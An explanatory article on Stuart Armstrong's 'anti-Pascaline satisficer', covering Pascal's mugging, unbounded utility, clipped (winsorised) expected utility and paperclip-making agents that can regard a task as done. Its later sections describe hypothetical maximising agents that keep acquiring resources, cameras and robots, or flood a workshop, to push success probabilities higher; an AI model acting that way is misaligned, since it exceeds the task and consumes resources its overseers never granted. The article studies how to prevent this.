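# The anti-Pascaline satisficer: an agent that ignores small chances of being deceived

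## Tiny probabilities, enormous payoffs and agents that settle for enough

The anti-Pascaline satisficer is a design for an artificial agent that can regard a modest goal as met and then has no reason to keep working on it. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in April 2015 in a short post, *Anti-Pascaline satisficer*. The design gives the agent a goal with a ceiling, such as making ten paperclips. It also has the agent ignore the very best and very worst outcomes it can foresee when their probability is small enough, an idea from *Anti-Pascaline agent*, posted the month before. The name refers to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that any chance of eternity in heaven, however slim, justifies a wager on God. Both posts belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain.

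### Expected utility

Decision theory usually starts from a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In an example from Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a fair coin pays the player six dollars on heads and costs four on tails. For an agent that counts each dollar as one unit of utility, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1. A maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest expected utility, would play, because refusing has an expected utility of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility maximisation as the prevailing theory of how to pursue whatever ends one has, and lists infinite or unbounded value as one of four major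 challenges to it.

Utility need not be proportional to money, lives or anything else that can be counted. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of lives it saves. It will save 100 people for certain (utility 10) rather than take a one-in-ten chance of saving 2,000 (expected utility about 4.5), although the gamble saves twice as many people on average.

Puzzles arise when utility is unbounded, so that for every outcome there is another with twice the utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its modern form in the 1940s, inferred utilities from an agent's choices between gambles. If getting nothing has utility zero, then B has twice the utility of A exactly when the agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and having an even chance of B and otherwise nothing. For an agent with unbounded utility, there must therefore be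 a prize for which it would pay $100 at odds of one in a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* drew this consequence and could think of no prize worth $100 at those odds.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars. He claims that our world is a computer simulation and threatens to use magic powers from outside it to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he isn't paid. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. The stranger's number has four arrows and is far larger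 still.

Yudkowsky had in mind a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which the initial probability of a hypothesis halves with every bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. The stranger's story needs a long program, because it has to specify an outer universe, its laws and an operator who cares about five dollars. His number adds very little to that length, since a few lines of code can compute 3↑↑↑3 and another arrow hardly lengthens them. If the extra arrow adds ten bits, the story becomes about a thousand times less probable, while the number of victims grows by a factor too large to write out. A mugger who isn't believed can therefore always raise the stakes with little loss of credibility.

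The possibility that refusing would save those people probably doesn't cancel the possibility that the stranger's threat is real. Yudkowsky accepted cancellation as an answer to Pascal's original wager, where for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it, and the infinite stakes are all the same size. Finite stakes have to cancel exactly, and these probably don't, because people do what they say somewhat more often than chance would dictate, which makes the stranger's word faint evidence. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a probability written as a decimal point, a Bible's length of zeros and a 1 still gives practically 3↑↑↑↑3. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried about a machine that would do this calculation and act on it, treating the whole Earth as negligible by comparison.

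The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer and used smaller numbers. In his dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), published in the journal *Analysis*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in exchange for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man is honest at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 20,000 livres, 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is far less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100 and doubts that he even has the money.

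The mugger then claims to be a magician who can supply any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives one chance in a quadrillion (10^15) that the powers are real, and one in ten quadrillion that the mugger has them and will also keep any promise he makes that night. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, which the two agree to call one unit of utility. Ten quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers a hundred times that:

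10^−16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99.

Pascal has said that his utility is unbounded and that two days of happiness are twice as good as one. He finds no flaw in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet.

Baumann (2009), in a reply in the same issue, observed that Pascal conceded too much by fixing his probability before he heard the promise. Had he waited, he could have lowered it again, as he did with the 20,000 livres. Bostrom's version is easier to follow than Yudkowsky's, but Yudkowsky complained in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that its payoff is too small to cause a real problem, since he would happily give a random stranger less than one chance in 10^18 of having such powers. Even an offer to save 10^100 lives can be refused if the full story takes more than 332 bits to write down, because its probability is then below 10^−100 and the expected gain is tiny. That answer fails for an offer of a googolplex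 lives, because the story would have to be about 10^100 bits long, far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe, and it is plainly shorter than that.

### When the sum has no value

A maximiser with unbounded utility faces problems even if it never meets a mugger. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. The expected utility is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that a coin toss for the right to play has the same infinite expectation as the game itself, and so does a game with all the prizes doubled. The maximiser therefore can't use expected utility to choose between them.

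*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (Peter de Blanc, 2007) proves that a sufficiently open-minded agent faces a version of this game even if nobody offers it, because the agent's own beliefs create one. The agent in the proof puts a number into an unknown environment and gets a number back. It gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen so far, with a computable lower bound on each probability. Its utility is a computable, unbounded function of the number it gets back. To evaluate an input it has not yet tried, the agent must multiply each rule's probability by the utility of the result under that rule, then add up these products over all the rules.

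An infinite sum can settle on a value only if its terms shrink towards zero, and De Blanc showed that infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have a size of 1 or more. Suppose all computer programs are listed in order and run on the new input, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns. No program can compute B, and B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. The lower bounds on the probabilities are computable, so the rate at which they can shrink is computable too. B(n) is therefore larger than one divided by the relevant lower bound infinitely often. In each such case, the program that returned B(n) can be used to construct a rule that agrees with every past observation and next produces an outcome whose utility, positive or negative, has a size of at least B(n). Multiplying that utility by the rule's probability gives a term with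 a size of at least 1, so the sum never settles, whichever input the agent considers. Bounded utilities give a sum that settles, so under these assumptions a computable utility function yields usable expectations exactly when it is bounded.

Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. This agent has to choose a policy, a rule that fixes what it does after every possible observation. If its utility is a computable function of what it perceives and has no upper or lower limit, no policy has an expected utility. The agent therefore cannot rank paying the mugger against refusing him, or either one against any other option.

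De Blanc listed four ways to avoid the theorem by changing its assumptions: let utility depend on something other than perceptions, use a utility function that no program can compute, consider fewer hypotheses, or bound the utility, which he thought might be the simplest. An agent that considers only finitely many hypotheses, each with a finite payoff, avoids the theorem but is still vulnerable to the mugger, who promises only a finite payoff.

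### The usual replies

Bounding the utility function stops both problems in principle, but it is hard to decide where to put the bound. If the bound is enormous, the agent remains open to muggers who make slightly more modest claims, as Armstrong remarked in the discussion under *Anti-Pascaline agent*. Gwern objects that if the bound is low, an agent that reaches it has no reason left to act.

Another reply is that the probability should fall as the promised payoff grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of vast numbers of people, so the chance of being that person should shrink in proportion to the numbers. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky examined a drawback of this reply. Someone who starts with a probability of one in a googolplex would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to be convinced, so they would still disbelieve a mugger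 who had just torn open the sky.

One can also simply ignore probabilities below some threshold. Armstrong's design is a relative of this last reply, and he cheerfully called it unprincipled.

Philosophers have not agreed on any of the three. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) uses "fanaticism" for the view that one should accept any finite loss for a tiny chance of a large enough gain. He examines the arguments on both sides and concludes that a range of attitudes to such risks can be rational, and that only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite are irrational.

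### Two kinds of satisficer

If wanting too much makes an agent vulnerable, an agent that wants only enough looks safer. Such an agent is usually called a satisficer, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Armstrong distinguished them in an earlier post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). In the sense he preferred, a satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. If it gets one unit of utility per paperclip and its target is nine, it can stop when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the other sense, a satisficer is a maximiser with a capped utility. If the cap is nine units, ten or ten billion paperclips are worth no more to it than nine.

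A commenter on the post found a case where they differ. One option is a 10^−100 chance of getting 10^101 paperclips, and the other is nine paperclips for certain.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected paperclips, counting none beyond nine |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips | 10 | 9 × 10^−100 |
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |

The agent with a target uses the middle column. Both options reach nine, so it may take the gamble, which will almost certainly produce no paperclips. The agent with capped utility uses the right-hand column and takes the nine paperclips.

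The target also doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent will choose. Another commenter expected a satisficer to prefer 20 paperclips for certain to a 90 per cent chance of 3↑↑↑3. Armstrong answered that an agent with a target of nine would find both acceptable and would need another rule to break the tie. An agent with utility capped at nine would take the 20 without such a rule, because the certain option gives it 9 and the gamble 8.1.

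The first kind of satisficer could accept the offer from Bostrom's mugger, because its expected surplus is 99 units and the agent is looking for only nine. An agent whose utility is capped at nine would refuse, because the promise adds at most 9 × 10^−16 units of expected utility, while giving up the wallet loses it one unit.

A low cap therefore solves the first of the two problems Armstrong took up in 2015, that a tiny chance of a huge gain can decide everything an agent does. He wanted a solution that would also work for agents with larger goals, and he was reluctant to fix a bound in advance, because high utility causes trouble only when combined with low probability. A low cap does not solve the second problem, which is that an agent with capped utility is still a maximiser. After making its ten paperclips, it cannot be quite certain that it has not miscounted or dreamt them. Another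 paperclip, or another camera to count them, would make success slightly more probable, so the agent always has more to do.

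## An agent that ignores the best and worst slivers of its distribution

Armstrong wanted a limit based on probabilities for goals too large for a low cap. For each plan, the agent he described in *Anti-Pascaline agent* considers the distribution of its possible utilities, treats the best and worst slivers as no more extreme than the outcomes next to them, and then takes the average.

### How the agent chooses

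The agent chooses only once, among whole policies (each written M), which may make some decisions at random. Armstrong took the idea of a single choice from updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses its whole plan at the start and does not reconsider as evidence comes in. A cut-off is also a reason to choose only once, because new evidence can push an outcome's probability from just below the cut-off to just above it. An agent that reapplied the cut-off after every observation would keep abandoning its earlier plans.

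The agent has a utility function u and a cut-off ε, a small probability such as one in a thousand. It finds two bounds for each policy. The upper bound, max(M), is the lowest number such that the policy's chance of yielding that much utility or more is at most ε. The lower bound, min(M), is the highest number such that the policy's chance of yielding that much utility or less is at most ε. The agent counts every utility above max(M) as max(M) and every utility below min(M) as min(M), then takes the probability-weighted average. This average is the policy's clipped expected utility, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest one. Armstrong used the same ε for both bounds, though he saw no fundamental reason to.

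He didn't work through a whole distribution in the post, but the definitions are easy to apply. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a policy has five possible results.

| Probability | Utility | Utility after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| 0.099 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0004 | −50,000 | 0 |

The agent's chance of getting a million is below the cut-off, while its chance of getting 40 or more is 0.0996, so the upper bound is 40. By the same reasoning, the lower bound is 0. The policy's ordinary expected utility is about 591, nearly all of it from the top row, but its clipped expected utility is only about 11. A maximiser would therefore choose this policy over one that yields 12 for certain, while Armstrong's agent would take the 12.

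The definition of max(M), read literally, fails in this example because there is no lowest number with the required property. The chance of getting at least 40.01 is below ε, and so is the chance of getting at least 40.0001, but the chance of getting at least 40 is not. The upper bound therefore has to be the limit that the numbers with this property approach. The lower bound needs the same change. As a result, a prize with a probability of exactly ε is ignored.

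A single formula gives the same result. Line up the outcomes from worst to best, and let q(t) be the utility at the point where a fraction t of the total probability lies behind, so that q(0.5) is the median. The clipped expected utility is

ε·q(ε) + ∫ q(t) dt [from t = ε to t = 1 − ε] + ε·q(1 − ε).

The integral uses the actual utilities of outcomes in the middle of the distribution. The two outer terms assign every outcome in each sliver the utility at that sliver's inner edge.

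Statisticians call this a winsorised mean, after the biostatistician Charles Winsor, and use it to keep a few extreme observations from dominating an average. Zhao and Poudyal (2023), in *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing*, apply it to insurance premiums, which a handful of enormous claims can distort. They prefer it to trimming, which discards the extremes and averages the rest, because an extreme claim may be genuine. The two methods give similar answers for the policy in the table but can differ a lot near the cut-off. If a prize of 1 has a probability of 0.0015, trimming removes two thirds of that chance and leaves a value of about 0.0005, whereas clipping keeps the full 0.0015.

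Philosophers have arrived at similar rules. Kosonen (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines one that is close to Armstrong's but clips gains and losses separately, and so needs a natural zero point between them. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, discuss a related rule that ignores the tails. They also explain why simply dropping every improbable outcome doesn't work. If someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year, each exact length has a probability of zero, so the simple rule would drop them all. The simple rule also depends on how outcomes are described, because one can always split a likely outcome into a trillion slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. Armstrong's bounds depend only on the chance of reaching a given level of utility, so splitting an outcome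 this way doesn't change them.

Beckstead and Thomas let the tails break ties between options that are otherwise equal. Armstrong's agent has no such rule, so it is indifferent between taking and refusing a free ticket whose only effect is a 0.0005 chance of a fortune.

Clipping also gives a value to gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. As long as every outcome has a finite utility, a policy's clipped expected utility lies between two finite bounds. In the St Petersburg game, with ε at 0.001, the upper bound is 1,024. The first ten prizes contribute 1 unit each and all the later ones together contribute 1 more, so the game is worth 11 units. Doubling all the prizes makes it worth 22, and a coin toss for the right to play is worth 5, so the agent can rank all three. These figures depend on ε. With ε at one in a million, the original game is worth 21.

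### Clipping compared with a fixed bound

Suppose an agent with ε = 0.001 will end up with a utility of exactly zero without an offer. We can compare it with a maximiser whose utility stops rising at 1,000. Both are certain to receive the offers in the table, and the figures exclude any price.

| Offer | Expected utility | Clipped expected utility | Expected utility, capped at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
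| Mugger's promise of 10^18, at probability 10^−15 | 1,000 | 0 | 10^−12 |
| Prize of 1, at probability 0.00075 (0.75ε) | 0.00075 | 0 | 0.00075 |
| Prize of 1, at probability 0.0015 (1.5ε) | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Prize of 1,000,000, at probability 0.5 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 |

Both agents refuse to give the mugger a wallet worth 1 unit, however much he promises. But they value small prizes differently. Armstrong's agent assigns no value to a raffle ticket with a 0.00075 chance of winning, but full value to one with twice that chance. The capped agent values both tickets as a maximiser would, because a cap affects only large utilities.

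The last row shows the drawback of a fixed bound. For the capped agent, an even chance of a million is no better than an even chance of a thousand. Beckstead and Thomas give a more striking case, a choice between two coin tosses. The first brings 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second brings 10^80 years of happy life on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10^10 years already takes an agent very close to its bound, it will prefer the first toss. It gives up an even chance of 10^70 times as much happy life to avoid an even chance of one more hour of misery. Armstrong's agent would prefer the second toss, as a maximiser would, because a probability of one half is far from the cut-off.

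Its choices are stranger close to the cut-off. Beckstead and Thomas observe that, under tail discounting, a chance of improving 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of improving one if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second just above it. The same is true of clipping. Probabilities just above the threshold create the opposite problem, because a large enough prize will outweigh any sure gain.

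Their story of a devil at a deathbed illustrates this. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the remaining chance by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of living any longer is less than one in 10^21. Armstrong's agent, with ε at 0.001 and a utility of one unit per year, would want to stop after 6,904 swaps, because the next would put its chance below the cut-off. By then it would have exchanged a certain year for a chance barely above one in a thousand, and it would rank that ticket above all the others.

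### A mugger who knows the cut-off

Bostrom's mugger asked Pascal for his probability and then named a large enough reward. That method fails against Armstrong's agent, so a mugger who knows ε has to raise the agent's probability that he is honest. If that probability starts at 10^−15, he needs evidence that is about a trillion times likelier if he is honest than if he is lying, or about 40 bits. This is much harder than naming a larger reward. Once the probability passes the cut-off, though, there is no limit to what he can ask. At a probability of 0.0011, a promise of 10^18 units has a clipped value of 1.1 × 10^15, so the agent would hand over far more than a wallet.

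The evidence also has to be of a kind the agent considered likely enough in advance. The agent chose its policy at the start, so its decision depends on how likely it then thought it was that such a mugger would appear, prove himself and deliver the reward. Suppose it put the chance of ever meeting a stranger who tears open the sky at one in a million. If it meets one, it may be entirely convinced, but under its policy his reward still counts for no more than max(M), the top of its ordinary range. Unlike someone who follows Hanson's reply to the mugging, Armstrong's agent can believe the stranger and still give his offer very little weight.

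Muggers can also pool their chances. Suppose that three of them approach the agent, each with an independent probability of 0.0004 of delivering 10^18 units. One mugger's offer is worth nothing to the agent, and neither are two together, since the chance that at least one delivers is just under 0.0008. With three the chance is just under 0.0012, and an agent that chooses one policy for all three encounters will pay every mugger. Zhao and Poudyal prove more generally that the winsorised mean of a sum can be larger than the sum of the winsorised means. Kosonen finds a similar jump under a rule that ignores small chances, where a number of gambles can be negligible even when taken together, but adding one more makes the whole series count.

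It would take about a trillion muggers as implausible as the one in the table to sway the agent, and their chances of having the powers they claim would have to be independent. If they all claimed powers from the same outer universe, they would have little effect, because either all of them have the powers or, almost certainly, none of them does.

An agent that applied the cut-off separately to each encounter would refuse all three of the muggers who pooled their chances. But it would pay the man who tore open the sky, because it would act on its beliefs at that moment. So each way of applying the cut-off is vulnerable to a trick that doesn't work on the other.

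A mugger does not have to supply the whole chance, because the bounds depend on everything that might happen to the agent. Suppose the agent already has a 0.0009 chance of winning a million units from another source, and ignores that chance. If a mugger can add 0.0002, the total rises to 0.0011 and the agent counts all of it. The agent would then pay him up to 1,100 units for the increase, whereas a maximiser would pay at most 200.

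Kosonen points out that a rule of this type still allows paying the mugger when the agent has a non-negligible chance of an equally great payoff for unrelated reasons, such as a belief that it may go to heaven. Armstrong's definitions have the same result. If the agent gives a probability of 0.002 to receiving 10^18 units anyway, its upper bound is already about 10^18. The mugger's promise of the same amount, at a probability of 10^−15, then adds almost its full expected value of 1,000 units, and the agent gives up its wallet. Kosonen describes a variant that avoids this by comparing each outcome with what would have happened anyway.

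A more cunning mugger adjusts his offer to the victim's beliefs. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a gang of such muggers. Each one asks Pascal for his probability p that the man is honest, then offers 1.5/p days of happy life, so the deal always looks 1.5 times as good as the wallet. Pascal's friend Arnauld persuades him to plan ahead for his own mistakes. In the simplest version, half the muggers have a true probability of 10^−16 and half have 10^−20, and Pascal is no better than chance at telling them apart. The average true probability is therefore about 5 × 10^−17 whatever he guesses.

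If Pascal guesses the higher figure, the mugger offers 1.5 × 10^16 days. At the average probability these are worth about 0.75 units, less than the wallet, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower figure, the offer rises to 1.5 × 10^20 days, worth more than 7,500 units, and he should plan to accept. His best plan is therefore to turn down the muggers who strike him as honest and pay the ones who strike him as especially dishonest. This plan makes sense, despite sounding absurd, because an unusually low estimate is more likely to be an underestimate and also draws a larger offer. Planning doesn't protect him from a mugger who offers enough, either. In Arnauld's second model, where Pascal's errors spread over several orders of magnitude, the right correction is always finite, so some offers are still large enough to accept.

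Armstrong's agent can ignore both versions of the offer. The true probability is far below ε whether it is 10^−16 or 10^−20, so an error by a factor of 10,000 doesn't change the agent's decision. The gang would do better to look for victims whose estimates lie close to the cut-off. If the true probability is 0.0009, just below the cut-off, and the agent believes it is 0.0011, just above it, an offer that should be worth nothing to the agent can be worth any amount the mugger names.

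### Should the utility function change instead?

A commenter on *Anti-Pascaline agent* thought that Armstrong should change the agent's utility function, u, rather than its decision rule. Suppose that by giving up 1 unit of utility, the agent can get a probability ε/2 of winning a prize with a utility of 4/ε. If ε is 0.001, that is a one in 2,000 chance of 4,000 units. The chance has an expected utility of 2, twice what the agent would give up, yet Armstrong's agent refuses. The critic argued that refusing amounts to saying the prize isn't worth 4,000 units, since a utility function is meant to record which risks are worth taking for which outcomes. A designer who wants the agent to refuse must either distrust its probabilities or not hold the values that u represents. The critic thought the second was true of Armstrong and advised building an agent that maximises the designer's real values.

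The critic also suspected that the design gave the agent intransitive preferences, in which a half chance of B beats A, a half chance of C beats B and so on, but a tiny chance of Z loses to A. Armstrong replied that once the agent has chosen its policy, it is an ordinary maximiser of the clipped utility. He was right, because the agent ranks policies by a single number, and such a ranking cannot be circular. The critic's chain violates a different axiom, independence, which would allow those comparisons to be combined.

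The critic is right that u no longer has its usual meaning, but no other utility function would reproduce the agent's behaviour. The agent refuses to pay 1 unit for a 0.0005 chance of the prize, as if the prize were worth less than 2,000 units, yet it would pay up to 6 units for a 0.0015 chance, as if the prize were worth 4,000. Following the critic's advice would therefore mean giving up one of these choices, and a designer who wants to keep both has to give up ordinary expected utility.

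Distrust of the probabilities would not justify the cut-off either. Arnauld's calculations suggest that an agent that allows for its own errors should revise some tiny estimates down and others up, rather than ignore them all.

Armstrong defended the design by denying that people have utility functions. They have desires, moral sentiments and principles, which they have to translate into numbers. One common principle is to give similar weight to the happiness of similar beings, which makes unbounded utility the natural first choice. But the same people don't want to pay muggers. Their values are firm about everyday events and tentative about extreme ones, and Armstrong was willing to bet that most people who fixed their values for extreme outcomes would want to revise them after living in the worlds they had described. His agent follows the simple utility function until it reaches the region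 where muggings become possible.

That argument is a reason for caution about extreme outcomes at any probability. A world of 10^50 people is equally hard to imagine whether its probability is one in ten or one in ten thousand. With ε at 0.001, Armstrong's agent uses u unchanged in the first case, where an error in u would matter more, and clips it in the second. If tentative values were the main worry, limiting utility itself would address it more directly.

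Armstrong also argued that a fixed bound is arbitrary, whereas his own bound lies wherever the probability becomes very low. This is only partly convincing, because someone still has to choose ε. Another commenter warned that a bound set too low would ignore gains some people care about greatly, such as humanity's expansion across the universe. A cut-off set too high can ignore the same gains when they are improbable. The cut-off's real advantage is that a designer can choose it without knowing how much utility the world has to offer. The same ε could serve an agent that makes paperclips and an agent that settles galaxies, while a fixed bound would need a new value for each.

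Finally, the critic doubted that muggers are the real danger, because an agent with unbounded utility should have better ways to pursue an enormous payoff than handing money to a stranger. Armstrong answered that there may be no better way, since a mugger can promise more than anything else could plausibly deliver. The critic replied that if the agent were sure of this, it would be facing the only chance in all of history to get an outcome that good, and paying might be reasonable. If the critic is right that better ways exist, the cut-off can make the agent ignore those too. A research project with one chance in 2,000 of an enormous benefit falls below a cut-off of 0.001, just as the mugger's offer does, and Armstrong's agent would spend nothing on it if nothing else could produce a benefit on that scale.

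## A paperclip maker that can regard its job as done

An agent that wants only ten paperclips is safe from Pascal's muggers, but there is always a small chance that it has failed without noticing. In April 2015 Armstrong used the lower cut-off to make the agent ignore that chance.

### The endless checker

Suppose an agent gets one unit of utility for each paperclip it makes, up to ten, and has apparently just made the tenth. It still assigns some probability δ to having made none, so its expected utility is 10(1 − δ), or 9.9 if δ is one in a hundred. A maximiser will keep trying to raise this towards 10. In *Anti-Pascaline satisficer*, Armstrong pictured it making two spare clips, then 20 more, then an absurdly large number more, then installing cameras to count them and robots to patrol the cameras.

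Bostrom had described the same behaviour in 2012, in a passage quoted in a forum post called *A Little Puzzle about Termination*. His agent has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it tests them repeatedly and acquires more resources for further tests. Each test is less useful than the last, but the agent carries on as long as it gives up nothing to get the resources and no other action has a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggested research on how to ask for ten paperclips without asking for the universe to be devoted to a slightly better chance of success.

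*Task (AI goal)*, an article in the online encyclopaedia Arbital, which covers AI alignment, uses the enchanted broomstick from Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as an example. The broomstick gets a utility of 1 if a cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and otherwise 0. It can never be certain that it has finished this seemingly limited job, because its cameras may be broken and a careful reasoner never gives a matter of fact a probability of exactly 1 (Cromwell's rule). Another bucket of water always makes it a little more probable that the cauldron is full enough, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

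Arbital's *Mild optimization* states that if every option an agent has can be improved by spending one more erg (a tiny unit of energy), the agent will use up all the energy in the universe.

One commenter on Armstrong's post couldn't see why the agent would make more paperclips, since if it is dreaming, the extra clips are dream clips too. Extra clips can't settle whether the agent is dreaming, but they can reduce its doubt about whether enough of its clips are good. Suppose each clip has an independent 1 per cent chance of being defective. With ten clips, the chance of having fewer than ten good ones is 9.6 per cent. One spare reduces it to 0.5 per cent, and a second to 0.02 per cent. If there is also a 0.2 per cent chance that the agent is hallucinating its entire workshop, no number of spares will bring its doubt below 0.2 per cent, and it will have to look for other tests.

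Another commenter thought the agent might make more clips anyway, in case it had hallucinated only some of them. A reply pointed out that this objection doesn't matter much, because any check that uses up resources causes the same problem. Searching the universe for signs of a deceiving demon, for example, would use up a great many resources.

### Rounding the doubt away

Armstrong's remedy keeps the cap at ten and also has the agent ignore the worst ε of its distribution. He described only the case where the doubt equals the cut-off, and used ε for both. The definitions in *Anti-Pascaline agent* give the value for any doubt.

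If δ is greater than ε, the chance of having nothing is already too large to ignore. The lower bound is then 0, and clipping changes nothing. If δ is at most ε, the chance of having any amount short of ten is also at most ε. The lower bound then rises to 10, and the agent counts failure as if it were success. The clipped expected utility is therefore

10(1 − δ) if δ > ε, and 10 if δ ≤ ε.

The upper cut-off makes no difference here as long as the chance of success is above ε. The values below use an ε of 0.001.

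| Doubt (δ) | Expected utility | Clipped expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.0011 | 9.989 | 9.989 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 0.0009 | 9.991 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

If defective clips were the only risk, this agent could stop after making two spares, when the probability that it had fallen short of its target would be about 0.0002. A capped maximiser would make a third spare, then a fourth.

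*A Little Puzzle about Termination* raises an objection to any rule of this kind. An agent that may stop when it is 99.9 per cent sure can't be certain that it is 99.9 per cent sure, so perhaps it has to check that as well, and so on for ever. The post answers that the agent only has to be 99.9 per cent sure and doesn't have to know that it is.

Uncertainty about the doubt needn't cause a regress either, because the agent can average over it. If it thinks its failure rate is equally likely to be 0.0004 or 0.0014, its doubt is 0.0009, which is below the limit of 0.001, so it can stop. A commenter on the post suggested a stricter rule, under which the agent stops only if it thinks its chance of success is unlikely to be below the target. Under that rule the same agent would have to continue, because it thinks there is an even chance that its failure rate is above 0.001.

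Arbital solves the broomstick's problem with a target, accepting any policy that has at least a 95 per cent chance of filling the cauldron. For an all-or-nothing goal, Armstrong's rule with ε at 0.05 accepts the same policies, provided at least one policy meets that target. So although his agent has a capped utility, it behaves here like a satisficer with a target.

The two rules differ when an agent can partly fail. Suppose one policy has a 1 per cent chance of producing nine clips instead of ten, while another has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing none. Both have an expected utility of 9.99, so an agent with a target of 9.99 would accept either. With ε at 0.001, Armstrong's agent values the second policy at 10 and the first at 9.99. It prefers a small risk of losing every clip to a larger risk of losing one, because only the smaller risk is within the cut-off.

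### Paying too much, then nothing

The jump at the cut-off distorts how much utility the agent will give up for a check. A check that reduces its doubt from 0.0011 to 0.0009 raises its clipped expected utility by 0.011, but its ordinary expected utility by only 0.002. The agent will therefore give up as much as five and a half times the utility that a maximiser would. It would give up no more for a check that removed all doubt, and once its doubt falls to 0.0009, it will give up nothing for further checks.

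The agent combines doubts from different sources before comparing them with the cut-off. Suppose there is a 0.0006 chance that its memory is faulty and an independent 0.0006 chance that its sensors have misled it. Each is below the cut-off, but together they come to just under 0.0012, so the agent isn't satisfied. Ruling out either one would satisfy it. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.012 units to rule out one of them and then nothing to rule out the other, whereas a maximiser would give up about 0.006 units for each.

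The total also depends on whether the faults would occur together. If the agent learns that both could only result from the same power surge, which has a probability of 0.0006, its doubt falls to 0.0006 and it can stop, even though neither fault has become less likely.

The allowance also makes the agent ignore some differences in how bad a failure would be. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.0008 to having no clips and another 0.0008 to being one clip short. The total is above the cut-off, but the chance of having no clips isn't, so the lower bound is nine and the agent treats complete failure as if it had lost a single clip. Ruling out either possibility would raise its value to 10, so it will use as many resources to rule out one as the other, although complete failure would lose ten times as many clips. If a recount takes fewer resources than a test for hallucinations, the agent will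 do the recount and leave the more serious possibility unchecked.

All these figures assume that the agent loses utility when it uses resources. If its utility depends only on paperclips, it loses nothing by using wire, electricity and land, so while its doubt is above the cut-off, it will use any amount of them to reduce that doubt even slightly. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination* thought the simplest solution was to subtract utility for the resources the agent uses. That would make a capped maximiser stop too, which raises the question of what the cut-off adds.

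Suppose the agent's doubt starts at 0.1, each check halves it, and the designers set a penalty of 0.015 units of utility per check. The maximiser makes six checks, because the seventh would gain it only about 0.008. Armstrong's agent makes the seventh because it ignores doubt below 0.001, so it counts the gain as just under 0.016. The maximiser with the penalty does slightly better here. But if the designers set the penalty at a billionth of a unit, the maximiser makes 29 checks, while Armstrong's agent still makes seven. With no penalty, the maximiser never stops, while Armstrong's agent has no reason to make an eighth check. The cut-off is useful mainly when the designers can't be sure that they have set a penalty for using every resource.

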